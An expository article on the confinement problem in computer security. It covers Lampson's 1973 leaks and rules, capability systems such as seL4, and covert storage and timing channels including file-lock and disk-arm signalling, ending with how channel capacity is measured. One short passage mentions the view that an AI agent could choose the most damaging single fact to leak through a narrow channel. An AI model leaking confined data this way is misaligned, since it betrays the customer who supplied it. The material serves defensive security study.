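# The confinement problem and capability-based solutions to it

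## Programs, authority and capabilities

The confinement problem in computer security is how to run an untrusted program on private data so that the program can do its work but cannot pass the data to anyone except its caller. Butler Lampson posed it in a short note in 1973. One long-standing family of solutions uses capabilities, a kind of reference that operating systems can use instead of file names and user identities to decide what a program may do.

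Suppose a person keeps a year's accounts in a file and wants a stranger's tax program to work out what she owes. The program has to read the accounts and write its result somewhere. It could also send the accounts to its author, or leave a copy where the author could pick it up later. The job requires neither, but she has no easy way to tell whether the program does either. Reading the program's code would tell her only if she had the code, and the skill and patience to go through all of it. In Lampson's terms, she is the customer, who supplies the private data, and the tax program is the service, the untrusted program that processes it.

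### The kernel and the user's rights

The kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, determines what the tax program can do once it is running. Lampson and his contemporaries called the kernel the supervisor. The processor holds a bit that is on while the kernel is running and off while an ordinary program is running. While the bit is off, the processor rejects any instruction that would change which regions of memory the program can reach. A program that needs a file therefore makes a system call, which turns the bit on and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel. The kernel then checks the request and either carries it out or returns an error.

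On most desktop and server systems, the check is based mainly on the user account. When the customer starts the tax program, the kernel labels the running program (a process) with her account and treats its requests as hers. If she may open her letters, so may the tax program. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses solitaire as an example. The game needs a window, some input from the user and perhaps one file for a saved game, yet on every widely used system of the time it ran with all of its user's authority. It could search her email and sell what it found without any part of the operating system malfunctioning. Phones and web browsers have since restricted many programs more tightly, but a program started from a command line still gets, by default, nearly all of the user's authority.

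### Two ways to open a file

Programs get this much authority for a practical reason, which Miller and Shapiro show by comparing two Unix commands that copy a file. One, adapted to the accounts example, is `cp accounts.txt backup.txt`. The shell, the program that reads what the user types, passes `cp` the two file names as strings. A string doesn't give access to a file, so `cp` has to pass each name to the kernel, which checks the user's account to determine whether to open the file. Since the user might have typed any two names, `cp` has to be able to open any file that she could open.

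The other command is `cat < accounts.txt > backup.txt`, and it has the same result. Here the shell opens both files before `cat` begins its work and passes along two file descriptors, small numbers that stand for entries in a table of open files. The kernel keeps a table of this kind for each process. `cat` never learns what the files are called, and for this job it needs no rights beyond those two entries. (On Unix it has the rest of the user's rights anyway.)

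When the `cp` command opens a file, the kernel identifies the user and checks the file's access control list, which records what each user may do with the file. The file descriptors that the `cat` command uses are close to capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and permits stated operations on it. The kernel does not check who the holder is, because holding the capability is the permission. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a capability to a ticket in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The seL4 Foundation's *Capabilities*, a lesson on the present-day kernel seL4, describes it as "a pointer with access rights".

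Access control lists and capabilities can record the same permissions. These permissions can be shown in a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, where each cell lists the permitted operations. In an example from Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished*, Alice may read `/etc/passwd` and write to `/u/markm/foo`, but has no access to `/etc/motd`, which Bob and Carol may read. An access control list is a column of this table, so the list for `/etc/motd` contains the names of Bob and Carol. A list of capabilities is a row, so Alice's list contains references to the two files she can use.

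The table doesn't show how its entries change or how a program refers to a file. With access control lists, a program gets a file's name from whoever typed it and the right to open the file from the user's account, whereas a capability combines the two. The lists also need names for their subjects, and someone has to keep those names up to date. Because processes start and end constantly, in practice, as Miller and colleagues observe, the lists name user accounts, whereas capability systems give each running instance of a program its own row.

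The owner of a file with an access control list can see who may open it and can remove a name. With capabilities, finding out who may open the file takes a search, because the capabilities are spread among their holders, who may have passed on copies. But it is easy to see what a particular program can reach directly, because that is listed in the program's row of the access matrix.

### Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor

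The word "capability" in this sense dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described a supervisor for computers that run many people's programs at once. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first such systems, each process in their design has a pointer to a list of capabilities, the C-list, which covers everything the process can use: segments of memory, input and output devices, directories, and other processes under its control. A capability for a segment specifies the permitted use (such as reading only, or reading and writing) and whether the holder owns the segment and may delete it. To use a capability, the process gives the supervisor its position in the list, and the supervisor looks it up.

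In this design a process can create an "inferior sphere", a subordinate program that begins with an empty C-list. The creator then grants it copies of capabilities from its own list, possibly with fewer rights, and cannot grant anything it does not hold. The main motive was debugging, since a programmer could try out a faulty procedure without risking her other files. The customer could run the tax program in the same way, by creating an inferior sphere, granting it a read-only capability for the accounts and a read-write capability for an empty segment to hold the result, and starting it. The program could not reach her letters because nothing in its C-list leads to them.

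Dennis and Van Horn also had a second way for one person to use another's program, the protected procedure. Its author hands out an "entry" capability. When a caller invokes it, a new process starts with the author's C-list plus one capability that the caller passes as a parameter. Apart from that parameter, the caller and the procedure have no access to each other's capabilities, which suits an author who has data of his own to guard. The customer has less control than she had with the inferior sphere, where she chose everything that the tax program could touch. She now passes her accounts to a program whose other capabilities the author chose and she cannot see.

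MIT soon used the design to build a time-sharing system for a PDP-1, a minicomputer with 12K words of memory and five typewriter terminals. Students used the system until the mid-1970s. In 1967, a group at the University of Chicago began a more ambitious machine with capabilities in the hardware, but never finished it. Later capability systems include KeyKOS, whose "factory" mechanism was an attempt to confine programs, and seL4, which is in use today.

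### Storing, weakening and passing capabilities

If a capability were ordinary data, the tax program could write out the bits of a capability for the letters and use it. Every capability system therefore prevents programs from writing capabilities as data. On the PDP-1, the C-list sat in a reserved stretch of each process's memory that only the operating system could examine or change. The Chicago machine had separate registers and memory segments for capabilities, and special instructions to move capabilities between the two. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, users never got data access to a capability segment because that would have let them fabricate capabilities. Another method adds a tag bit to each word of memory. The bit marks the word as a capability, and any ordinary write to the word clears the bit.

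seL4 does the job in software. Grosvenor and Walker (2026), in *seL4 Reference Manual*, describe tables called CNodes, which belong to the kernel and consist of slots, each either empty or holding one capability. A program refers to a slot by an address, and the address is a plain integer. The program may print it, guess it or send it to a friend, and none of this matters, because the kernel looks the number up in the caller's own tables. The number 12 in one program and the number 12 in another can lead to different objects, or to nothing. Heiser (2014), in lecture slides on seL4, describes the capabilities themselves as inaccessible to "userland", meaning to everything that runs outside the kernel.

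Programs manage their capabilities by making further requests to the kernel. The operation Copy puts a second capability for the same object into another slot. Mint does the same but can leave out some of the rights, so a program that can read and write a page of memory can make a capability that permits only reading. If a program requests more rights than the original carries, the kernel silently limits the new capability to the original's rights. The kernel also records which capabilities derive from which, and Revoke deletes every capability derived from a given one, including those in other programs' tables.

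Programs pass capabilities to each other in messages. A message in seL4 goes through an endpoint, a kernel object at which a sender and a receiver meet, and the sender needs a capability for the endpoint with the Write right. To send capabilities along with the data, the sender also needs the Grant right on its endpoint capability. The kernel then copies each capability being sent from the sender's slot to a slot that the receiver has chosen, and the sender keeps the original. Without Grant, the kernel delivers the data but not the capabilities. The kernel can therefore stop a program from giving away its access to the accounts, but the program can still send the receiver the figures in them.

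seL4 has no files among its kernel objects. A file there would be the business of a file server, an ordinary program that other programs reach through an endpoint. The server can mark each endpoint capability it hands out with a number, the badge. The kernel delivers the badge with every message, and the holder cannot alter it, so the server can tell a request on the accounts from a request on something else. The PDP-1 system had much the same device, though with six bits for the number it could tell apart only 64 objects.

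### Authority and the trusted computing base

A program can cause effects beyond those its own capabilities directly allow. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly to the objects it can reach, from authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice may read the file `/etc/passwd` and Bob may not. If Alice can send messages to Bob and sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although his permissions have not changed. Similarly, the tax program might have no capability for the network but have one for a printing service that can use the network. If that service sends documents to any printer address on request, the tax program has the authority to send the accounts out of the building.

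Authority is harder to work out than permission because it depends on what other programs do. One can cautiously assume that every program will pass on whatever it can. This gives an upper bound on authority that depends only on the arrangement of permissions. It can reliably rule out some effects, but the others remain only possible. Knowing how some of the programs behave can rule out more. For example, if the printing service accepts only the printer in the next room, the customer may not need to worry about it.

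But then she is relying on the printing service. The trusted computing base for a security claim is the code that must work correctly for that claim to hold, so it can differ from one claim to another. The kernel belongs to it in all the cases here, because a kernel that mixed up its tables would undo every rule in them. If the claim is that the accounts stay in the building, the printing service belongs to it too, unless the tax program has no capability that leads to the service. "Trusted" means that people depend on the code, whether or not it is reliable. Keeping the trusted computing base small is worth some effort, because people don't try forbidden routes in normal use, and a flaw that opens one can go unnoticed for years.

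### Protection, isolation and confinement

The customer might want any of three things from her operating system, and the word "sandbox" gets used for all of them.

A user who gives a tax program her financial accounts might also want to stop it from reading her letters or deleting her photographs. Access control lists can do this if she runs the program under a separate user account with few rights, and so can a short capability list (C-list). Much practical security work aims at this kind of protection, but it doesn't protect the financial accounts themselves, because a program that can reach only that one file and the network can still send the file over the network.

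Complete isolation is much stricter. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as a system of compartments between which neither information nor control can flow. A tax program on an unconnected computer in a locked room meets this definition, but while isolated it cannot receive the accounts or return a result. If the customer brings in her accounts on a disk and leaves with the finished return, she opens two paths, and whether the program can leak her accounts depends on where else those paths lead.

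Confinement keeps those two paths open and tries to close the others. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term to mean letting a borrowed program have data while preventing it from releasing them. More exactly, confinement is a constraint that stops a running program from passing its input to anyone but its caller. It concerns data the customer has deliberately given the program, so protecting her other files does not confine the program. Confinement also does not make the program honest in other ways, so a confined tax program can still get the tax wrong, on purpose or by accident.

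The inferior sphere with its two capabilities clearly protects the letters, but the C-list alone does not determine whether the sphere also confines the program. If the tax program's author can also read the segment for the result, the program can leak the accounts to the author through it.

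## Lampson's statement of the problem and his rules

A result segment that the author can read is only one way the accounts can leak. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) listed seven, some of them through parts of the system that people wouldn't ordinarily think of as a means of communication, and proposed rules for blocking them. The three-page note has no formal model or experiments, and Lampson calls its reasoning a plausibility argument.

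Lampson assumed that a customer can restrict the service to the items it needs as input or output, as with Dennis and Van Horn's inferior sphere. He also left out how to protect the service from the customer. He addressed the harm that remains possible even when these protections work.

### Wrong answers and leaked data

In Lampson's note, the customer and the service are both programs. A person starts the tax program through another program, so she can stand in for the customer in this example. The third party is the service's owner, here the tax program's author.

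Lampson saw two ways the service could still injure the customer. It might not perform as advertised, or it might leak her input to its owner. He knew of no general technical remedy for bad output short of certifying the program, but if the tax program gets her tax wrong, she can use the incorrect return to support a claim for compensation.

A leak generally leaves no evidence. The customer's return may be correct, and her accounts are still in the file where she put them. Jonathan Millen, who spent much of his career on covert channels (paths not meant to carry data), told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in an interview that he doubted anyone would ever know when the first real attack through such a channel took place. His only evidence of any attacks before 1999 was a workshop remark by Robert Morris, a government security scientist, who said there had been some but would not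 say more. Because customers can't expect to detect a leak afterwards, they have to rely on prevention, and Lampson saw some hope for technical safeguards there.

Lampson wanted to be able to confine an arbitrary program, so the customer should not need to know how the tax program works or what its author intended. Confinement may keep some programs from doing their job. A program that tries to leak data may fail partway through, and so may an honest one that fetches this year's tax rates from its author's computer.

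The constraint has one deliberate exception. A confined program may return any information to its caller, including secrets that belong to the program's owner. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder left this exception out of their definition of confinement. Taken literally, their definition would prohibit the tax program from returning the tax due, since that figure comes from the accounts.

The exception does the customer little harm, because she supplied the data. But Lampson's rules do not cover what she does with the result. The tax program could hide account numbers in the spacing of the finished return, and if she then sent the return to someone who passed it to the program's author, the numbers would reach him without any breach of confinement.

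### The leaks, numbered from 0

Leak 0 requires only that the tax program can keep data from one call to the next. The program can then collect the accounts, wait for its author to call it as if he were another customer, and return the accounts to him as its result.

Leaks 1 to 3 use ordinary facilities for storing and sending data. In leak 1, the service writes the accounts into a permanent file in its owner's directory, where he can collect them later. In leak 2, it writes them into a temporary file and grants its owner access. If he checks for the file often enough, he can read it before the service finishes and the file is deleted. Programs need scratch space, and Lampson thought it unreasonable to forbid temporary files. In leak 3, the service sends a message to a process that its owner controls.

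Leak 4 is the bill. The service can encode data in the amount, and nobody can cut this path because the owner must get a copy. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. A bill in whole dollars from 1 to 1,024 can still carry ten bits, enough to reveal the customer's income to the nearest thousand dollars, up to about a million. If the owner also pays for the computer time that the service uses, the amount of time can carry data in the same way, so Lampson proposed that the customer pay for it instead.

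Leak 5 uses file locks, and the next part explains it in detail. Lampson credits leaks 5 and 6 to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

In leak 6 the service changes its load on the system. It can vary how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, or how often it needs the supervisor to fetch parts of its memory from disk (paging). Another program running at the same time can observe the effect on the system's performance. Other users' work disturbs the signal, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding still gets the data through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect is not zero.

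This leak turned out to be practical. T. H. Van Vleck recalls on Multicians, a website about the time-sharing system Multics, that around 1976 he told his colleague Bob Mullen that such signals were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Mullen showed him two processes running on a large Multics installation at MIT under average load. When someone typed into the first, the second typed out the same text a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a letter. Both processes did only what the system's rules allowed. The sender either read certain pages of a public library file or left them alone. The receiver then read the same pages and timed each read, since a quick read meant that the page was already in memory.

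### Sending one bit through a file lock

Many systems have an interlock that prevents a file from being open for reading and writing at the same time, so that no program reads a half-changed file. Suppose the tax program may read, but not write, files of tax tables that its author keeps up to date. It can still signal to the author by holding one of these files open, because the author's own program will get an error when it tries to open that file for writing. The file then works as a variable that is true while it is open and false while it is closed, though its contents never change.

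Lampson wrote three short procedures for using a file in this way. To set the file to true, a program keeps trying to open it until it succeeds. To set it to false, the program closes it. To read the value, a program tries to open the file once. If it gets an error, the value is true; if the file opens, the value is false, and the program immediately closes it again. The first procedure may need several attempts because the other program may be briefly holding the file open to read its value.

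One file is not enough to send a message. If the author's program found the file open on two successive tests, it could not tell two 1s from a single long one. Lampson therefore uses three files. The file `data` holds the bit, `sendclock` signals that a bit is ready, and `receiveclock` signals that the other side has read it. Here is how the tax program sends a 1, with all three files closed at the start and the author's program already testing `sendclock` over and over:

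| Step | Action | `data` | `sendclock` | `receiveclock` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tax program opens `data` and then `sendclock`. | open | open | closed |
| 2 | The author's program gets an error on `sendclock`, so it tests `data`, gets another error and records a 1. It then opens `receiveclock`. | open | open | open |
| 3 | The tax program gets an error on `receiveclock` and closes `sendclock`. | open | closed | open |
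| 4 | The author's program finds that `sendclock` opens again, and closes `receiveclock`. | open | closed | closed |
| 5 | The tax program finds that `receiveclock` opens again, and can start on the next bit. | open | closed | closed |

The tax program leaves `data` open if the next bit is also a 1 and closes it if the bit is a 0. Then it opens `sendclock` again. By repeating these steps enough times, the program can leak all of the accounts, even though it has only read access to the author's files and the supervisor has enforced the interlock correctly throughout.

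Lampson's remedy is for the supervisor to make a copy when another program tries to write a file that a confined program is reading. The confined program continues reading from the copy, and the writer proceeds as if nobody had the file open. The author's program then never gets an error on `sendclock`, so it never detects that a bit is waiting. File locks can still leak data on present-day systems. In *MES-Attacks*, Shen, Zhang and Qu (2022) sent data through them on Linux and Windows, even between virtual machines.

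### From memorylessness to a trusted supervisor

Lampson's first rule, which deals with leak 0, is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning it cannot preserve information within itself from one call to another. He thought most systems of the time made this easy to enforce. In the programming language ALGOL, for example, a procedure is memoryless if it has no "own" variables (those that keep their values between calls) and refers to no global ones. Fenton called memoryless subsystems difficult to implement, but he meant subsystems that cannot communicate any unauthorised information about their input to the outside world, which is much closer to confinement itself. KeyKOS later did without the rule by giving each customer a fresh instance of the program.

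A memoryless program can still write a file or send a message while it runs. Lampson's next rule, total isolation, prevents this by forbidding a confined program to call any other program, where a call is any transfer of control that the program causes. Together with memorylessness, the rule is sufficient for confinement, but Lampson himself calls it quite impractical. It has to cover requests to the supervisor, because leak 5 shows that even a harmless-looking request, such as opening a file to read it, can carry data. Leak 6 shows that it also has to cover transfers to the supervisor that the program doesn't request, which happen whenever the program needs a page from disk or its turn on the processor ends, so a tax program that obeyed the rule could hardly run.

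Lampson avoids this problem by confining other programs as well, which is possible because confinement is a constraint on a running program and not a property of its code. If the tax program calls a currency converter that is also confined, the call creates no new way for data to leak. This would be enough if every program could be confined, but the supervisor cannot be, because it serves all the machine's users and has to keep data for them between requests.

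Under the third rule, transitivity, any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. Trusting a program here means believing that it will neither leak the data itself nor help a confined program to do so. The supervisor has to be trusted, yet in leak 5 a supervisor with no bugs helped to leak the accounts. So the rule works only if someone can write a supervisor that deserves this trust, which Lampson set out to argue is possible.

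### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

Lampson sorted the channels that a supervisor must guard into three categories. Storage channels use any storage maintained by the supervisor that the service can write to and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has a proper reason to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on the system load.

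Lampson says that all his examples except 4 and 6 use storage channels. His scheme therefore counts the file locks of leak 5 as a storage channel, although no data enters the files. The service changes the supervisor's record of which files are open, and the author's program reads that record by provoking errors. Many later writers would call this a covert channel, because they use the term more broadly and divide it into storage and timing channels. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, kept Lampson's three categories. Her model covers flows through legitimate and storage channels but leaves out covert ones, for which she, like Lampson, gives system load as the example.

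Lampson spends little time on storage channels. He considers the techniques for blocking them, such as copying the file, fairly straightforward, and thinks the main difficulty is identifying every kind of storage a supervisor has. Leak 5 shows how easy it is to miss one.

### Letting the customer write the bill

Lampson offers one principle for legitimate and covert channels, masking. The confined program must let its caller determine everything it puts into these channels. The customer would therefore set the amount of her own bill, which Lampson admits seems absurd at first sight.

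His answer is that industrial purchasing already works this way. A buyer sends a purchase order stating what she will pay, and the seller can refuse it. The tax program's author would publish his prices in enough detail for the customer to compute the bill, or a trusted intermediary could compute it automatically, and the service could reject the call if the amount was wrong. The author would still be paid properly, but the tax program could not encode anything in the bill because the customer's calculation would set the amount.

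A bill made out in this way can still reveal something. If the author charges a dollar per transaction, the bill shows how many transactions the accounts contain, no matter who calculates it, but the customer can see this from the price list before she agrees. The right to reject a call could also leak a bit of information each time, if the service could read the accounts before deciding and its owner learned the decision. Lampson does not discuss this, but requiring the service to accept or reject the call before it sees the accounts would prevent this leak.

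The scheme also works only if the customer can calculate the price. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a service whose billing routine is part of a complicated proprietary program. The owner can't practically rewrite the routine and won't share it, and the customer can tell only whether a bill is roughly plausible. She therefore can't mask the bill, and the service can use any plausible amount as a signal. Such pricing is common enough that masking seems less general than Lampson's comparison with purchase orders suggests, though a customer who cares about secrecy can insist on a fixed fee.

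### Enforcement and its cost

Masking works for a bill because the customer can write one herself. She cannot produce the tax program's load on the system. She can only specify it, for instance as ten seconds of running time and 200 disk reads, and the program might not comply. Lampson therefore adds a rule called enforcement, which requires the supervisor to make the confined program's input to covert channels conform to the caller's specification. If the tax program would finish in six seconds, the supervisor slows it down to ten, and if it reads the disk only 150 times, the supervisor adds 50 pointless reads. Anyone who watches the system's performance then sees the same load whatever the accounts contain.

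Lampson called this conceptually straightforward but warned that it could take a lot of resources. Van Vleck similarly wrote that to hide one process's demand for the processor from another, the Multics scheduler would have to allot time slots in advance and leave the processor idle when a process did not need its slot. This wastes capacity that other users could have used.

Lampson's easier alternative, if the customer is willing to accept some leakage, is to limit how much data the covert channels can carry. Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting the number of bits need not limit the harm, because a single bit can reveal that someone is likely to default on a loan or has a particular diagnosis. A low limit does protect the customer when the harm depends on leaking many bits of a record, but it may achieve almost nothing when a single fact is enough to cause harm and the service sends that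 fact.

He presents this as a problem mainly for AI agents, which can work out which fact would do the most damage, whereas an ordinary program has no basis for selecting one part of a record over another. That contrast seems overstated for Lampson's setting, because someone writing a malicious tax program can decide in advance to look for customers close to bankruptcy and have the program send only their names.

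### Whether the list is complete

In his abstract, Lampson promises "necessary conditions" for a solution, but in the body of the note he calls total isolation and masking sufficient. A necessary condition is one that every solution must meet, and total isolation can't be one, because the transitivity rule permits calls that total isolation forbids. For his argument to work, the rules must be sufficient, so that a customer who follows them knows her data are safe.

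Whether Lampson's rules are sufficient depends on whether his list of leaks is complete. A supervisor can control only the channels its designers know about, and a customer can specify the input only to channels she has heard of. Lampson says that someone has to enumerate all the channels and then block each one. He thought their number was surprisingly large, though not infinite, and he did not expect a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples covered the full range of possibilities he could think of, and for the purposes of the note he treated them as a complete enumeration. He therefore showed, informally, that his rules would work if there were no other kinds of channel. If there is another kind, a system could follow every rule and still leak, and the customer would probably never find out.

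The Multics experience supports Lampson's categories but also shows how much work it takes to enumerate the channels. Mullen's signal was an instance of leak 6, a kind of channel Lampson had foreseen. But a supervisor has to block particular channels, and Mullen pointed out that demand for the processor, the loading of disk caches and other shared resources would work about as well as page reads. Van Vleck concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel. This guides designers better than a list of examples, because they can search the system for resources that one process might have to wait for because of another. They still have to find all of them, and they can't simply remove them from a system meant to share one machine among many users.

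Another approach is to examine the service before it runs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a procedure, simple enough to build into most compilers, that can prove that a program's supposedly nonconfidential results do not depend on its confidential input. The paper names the confinement problem as an important application. If the amount on the bill counts as a nonconfidential result, such a proof would let the service write its own bill. But the check requires access to the tax program's code and guarantees nothing about a program that fails, so it does not achieve Lampson's aim of confining an arbitrary program. The proof also does not cover how long the program takes to produce its results.

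## Kinds of leakage channel and how their capacity is measured

Running time is among the hardest things for an operating system to hide. *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Lipner, 1975) examined which of Lampson's leaks a formally stated security policy could stop. Steven Lipner worked at the MITRE Corporation, where others were designing secure operating systems for the US Air Force. He concluded that such a policy could stop leaks through storage, but that leaks through time needed a different and much more demanding remedy.

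### Labels and virtual clocks

The policies he had in mind use mandatory access rules. With an ordinary access control list, the owner of a file decides who may read it, and any program she runs can change that decision. Under mandatory rules, the system gives every file and running program a label, such as Secret or Unclassified, that neither users nor their programs can override. A program may read only what is at or below its own level, and write only at or above it. The rule about writing is called the *-property (pronounced "star property").

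Suppose the customer's accounts are Secret and the tax program's author has only Unclassified access. The program has to run at Secret to read the accounts, so it cannot write to any file or send any message that the author can read. This stops Lampson's leaks 1 to 3 regardless of what the program's code does.

Lipner thought that a system could close storage and legitimate channels in this way with little loss of efficiency. Closing the covert channel, in Lampson's narrow sense of the term, seemed to him to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook 2007, *Confinement*).

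Lipner offered the high-water mark as an alternative to the *-property. Under this rule, each new file gets the label of the most secret thing its creator has read. *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Saltzer, 1975) points out that if other programs can detect that a file exists, whatever its label, a program can leak information through the number of files it creates. A program that can create anywhere from 0 to 1,023 files can send ten bits this way. The *-property appeared to prohibit file creation that less secret programs could detect, so Saltzer proposed renaming it the "confinement property".

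For timing channels, Lipner suggested giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on the program's own activity. When the author's program read a page from disk, its clock would advance by the same amount whether or not the tax program had slowed the disk. According to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner was unsure that this could work, because users also have a sense of time outside the system. The author could, for example, look at his watch. To prevent him from learning anything that way, the system would have to deliver his results at times that don't depend on the tax program, which wastes capacity just as Lampson's enforcement rule does.

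Virtual clocks have problems inside the machine too. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a US government manual, Gligor (1993) warns that many system functions need real, continuous time. Programs can also make their own clock, for example by having one process constantly increment a counter in shared memory. Adding random error to the clock has less overhead. Gligor reports a slowdown of only 5 to 6 percent on a VAX system, but the error slows a leak without closing the channel.

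### How "covert" came to include storage

Jonathan Millen learned of covert channels at a MITRE meeting about an experimental secure kernel. He recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that he had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, the formal model from which the *-property comes. The kernel's designer then explained that a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota.

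The proof was correct, but it covered only files and other labelled objects, and the disk quota had no label. An operating system keeps a lot of unlabelled information, such as how much space is left, which files are open and how full its tables are. Richard Kemmerer, who published a widely used method for finding covert channels in 1983, distinguished these variables, which covert channels use, from the data objects that people normally think of as holding information. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* similarly describes looking for unlabelled information that processes can both write and read. Its classic example is a shared disk that one process either fills or leaves with free space.

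By the 1980s, the term "covert" included these storage channels. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, defines a covert channel as one that a process can exploit to transfer information in violation of the security policy, and divides them into storage and timing channels. This division leaves out legitimate channels such as the bill. Millen treats those as information hiding, in which two parties who are allowed to communicate hide forbidden content in permitted messages.

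### Searching for channels with a matrix

Kemmerer's shared resource matrix is a method for finding the variables that a policy about files does not cover. A small system with one file of tax tables and four operations illustrates it. `open` opens the file for reading and returns its contents, and `close` closes it. `update` replaces the contents, but fails if the file is open. `status` reports whether the latest update succeeded. The tax program may call `open` and `close`, and its author's own program may call `update` and `status`.

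The analyst first lists every attribute that the operations share, then marks each operation that reads the attribute (R) or modifies it (M):

| Shared attribute | `open` | `close` | `update` | `status` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the tables | R | | M | |
| Whether the file is open | M | M | R | |
| Result of the latest update | | | M | R |

The analyst next adds the indirect reads. `status` reads the result of the latest update, which depends on whether the file was open, so it gets an R in the second row even though it never checks directly whether the file is open. `open` also gets an R there, because the contents it returns show whether an update took effect.

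The analyst then looks in each row for a possible sender and receiver. In the first row, the author's program modifies the contents and the tax program reads them, which is the file's intended use. In the third, only the author's program can modify or directly read the result, so it would be sending a message to itself. The second row contains a potential channel, because the tax program can change whether the file is open and the author's program can detect the change. Finally, the analyst checks whether this channel could be used in practice, and Lampson's procedure with three files shows that it could.

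If the system's designers changed `update` so that it no longer returned an error, the author could still get the same bit indirectly by calling `status`. Lampson's remedy, in which the tax program continues with its own copy of the file, works better because the update then always succeeds and nothing the author can read depends on the lock.

The matrix is only as accurate as the description of the system it is built from. Gligor compares a matrix for three variables of the operating system Secure Xenix, built from the reference manuals, with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. But analyzing source code by hand is slow, and one such analysis of Secure Xenix took two programmer-years.

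Tools that trace flows between variables, along the lines of Denning's work, produce false alarms. One such tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and 116 of them were false. A search for channels can miss real ones or bury them among false alarms, and in either case the customer can't tell how many remain.

### The disk arm

Kemmerer also meant his matrix to find timing channels. For these, the analyst also looks for a clock that the sender and receiver share and a way for the sender to vary the receiver's delay. This assumes that the analyst can tell a timing channel from a storage channel, which is difficult when the channel uses the movement of a disk arm.

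A disk drive reads data by moving an arm across circular tracks. To save time, many systems serve requests in the order in which the arm reaches them, sweeping first one way and then the other, much as a lift serves floors. Karger, Mason and colleagues, in *System and method for reducing storage channels in disk systems*, a patent from Digital Equipment Corporation, describe how to signal with it. With the tax program as sender, it goes like this:

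1. The author's program requests track 55 and waits for the arm to get there.
2. The tax program requests track 53 to send a 0, or track 57 to send a 1.
3. The author's program requests tracks 52 and 58 together.
4. If the arm is moving down towards 53, the request for 52 finishes first, and the author's program records a 0. If the arm is moving up towards 57, the request for 58 finishes first, and it records a 1.

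The author's program only has to see which request finishes first, so it needs no clock. Karger and colleagues call this a storage channel because the direction of the arm is stored state. But UC Davis' *Covert Channels*, a set of course slides, points out that the receiver could instead time each request, which makes the same channel look like a timing channel, and Gligor's manual lists it as a timing channel.

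John Wray, one of the inventors on the patent, objected to the division between storage and timing channels. He argued that some channels have aspects of both, and proposed a model of timing channels that allows for this (Wray 1992). Gligor agreed that there is no fundamental theoretical distinction and kept the two categories only for consistency with the Criteria.

The objection matters in practice because a designer who classifies the disk arm as a timing channel might try to close it by tampering with the clock, but the order of the two requests would still reveal the bit. One remedy that works is to withhold all results until the disk has finished every queued request, though the disk is then idle some of the time.

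Wray also claimed that his method and Kemmerer's could together identify all the channels in a computer system. That would have answered Lampson's doubt that there was any rigorous way to find them. But Gligor's manual, published a year later, says that no accepted method finds every timing channel, and that for these the matrix is no more effective than going through the system calls one by one.

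### How much a channel can carry

Since analysts can't remove every channel they find, they need to know how fast each one leaks. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information with as few errors as the sender likes. The concept comes from Claude Shannon's information theory.

Take a channel that carries one binary digit per use and flips it with probability p, whether it is a 0 or a 1. Its capacity in bits per use is

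1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures how uncertain the receiver remains about each digit. It is 0 when the channel never makes a mistake and 1 when p is 0.5, since the output is then no better than a coin toss. If other users' work disturbs the signal so much that 40 percent of the digits arrive wrong, H(0.4) is about 0.971 and the capacity is about 0.029 bit per use. At 100 uses a second, the channel carries about 2.9 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 88 seconds.

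The simplest way to get the message through is for the sender to repeat each digit and the receiver to take the majority. Even with 101 repetitions, the receiver would get about 2 percent of the digits wrong. Better codes spread the message over long blocks and approach the limit of about 34 uses of the channel per bit. Because a key is a short message, sending it with a real code would take somewhat more than 88 seconds, although a thief who can test guesses doesn't need to receive the last few bits.

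The formula applies only if 0s and 1s are equally likely to be garbled. In *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang show that a large class of covert channels, including one through a processor's scheduler, sometimes garble one digit but always deliver the other correctly. If 40 percent of the 1s arrive as 0s but every 0 arrives intact, the capacity rises to about 0.41 bit per use, and the key leaks in a little over six seconds. An analyst who measured the noise on the 1s and assumed the same for the 0s would underestimate the capacity by a factor of 14.

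The digits may also take different amounts of time to send. Millen's method for channels without noise counts how many different messages fit into a given time. Suppose a 0 takes one tick of the clock and a 1 takes two. A message that lasts t ticks begins either with a 0, which leaves t − 1 ticks for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves t − 2. The number of messages is therefore

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

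These are the Fibonacci numbers, and 89 different messages last exactly ten ticks. For large t, N(t) grows by a factor of about 1.618 per tick, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bit per tick. Sending equal numbers of 0s and 1s would give only 0.67, because the best codes use the quick digit more often.

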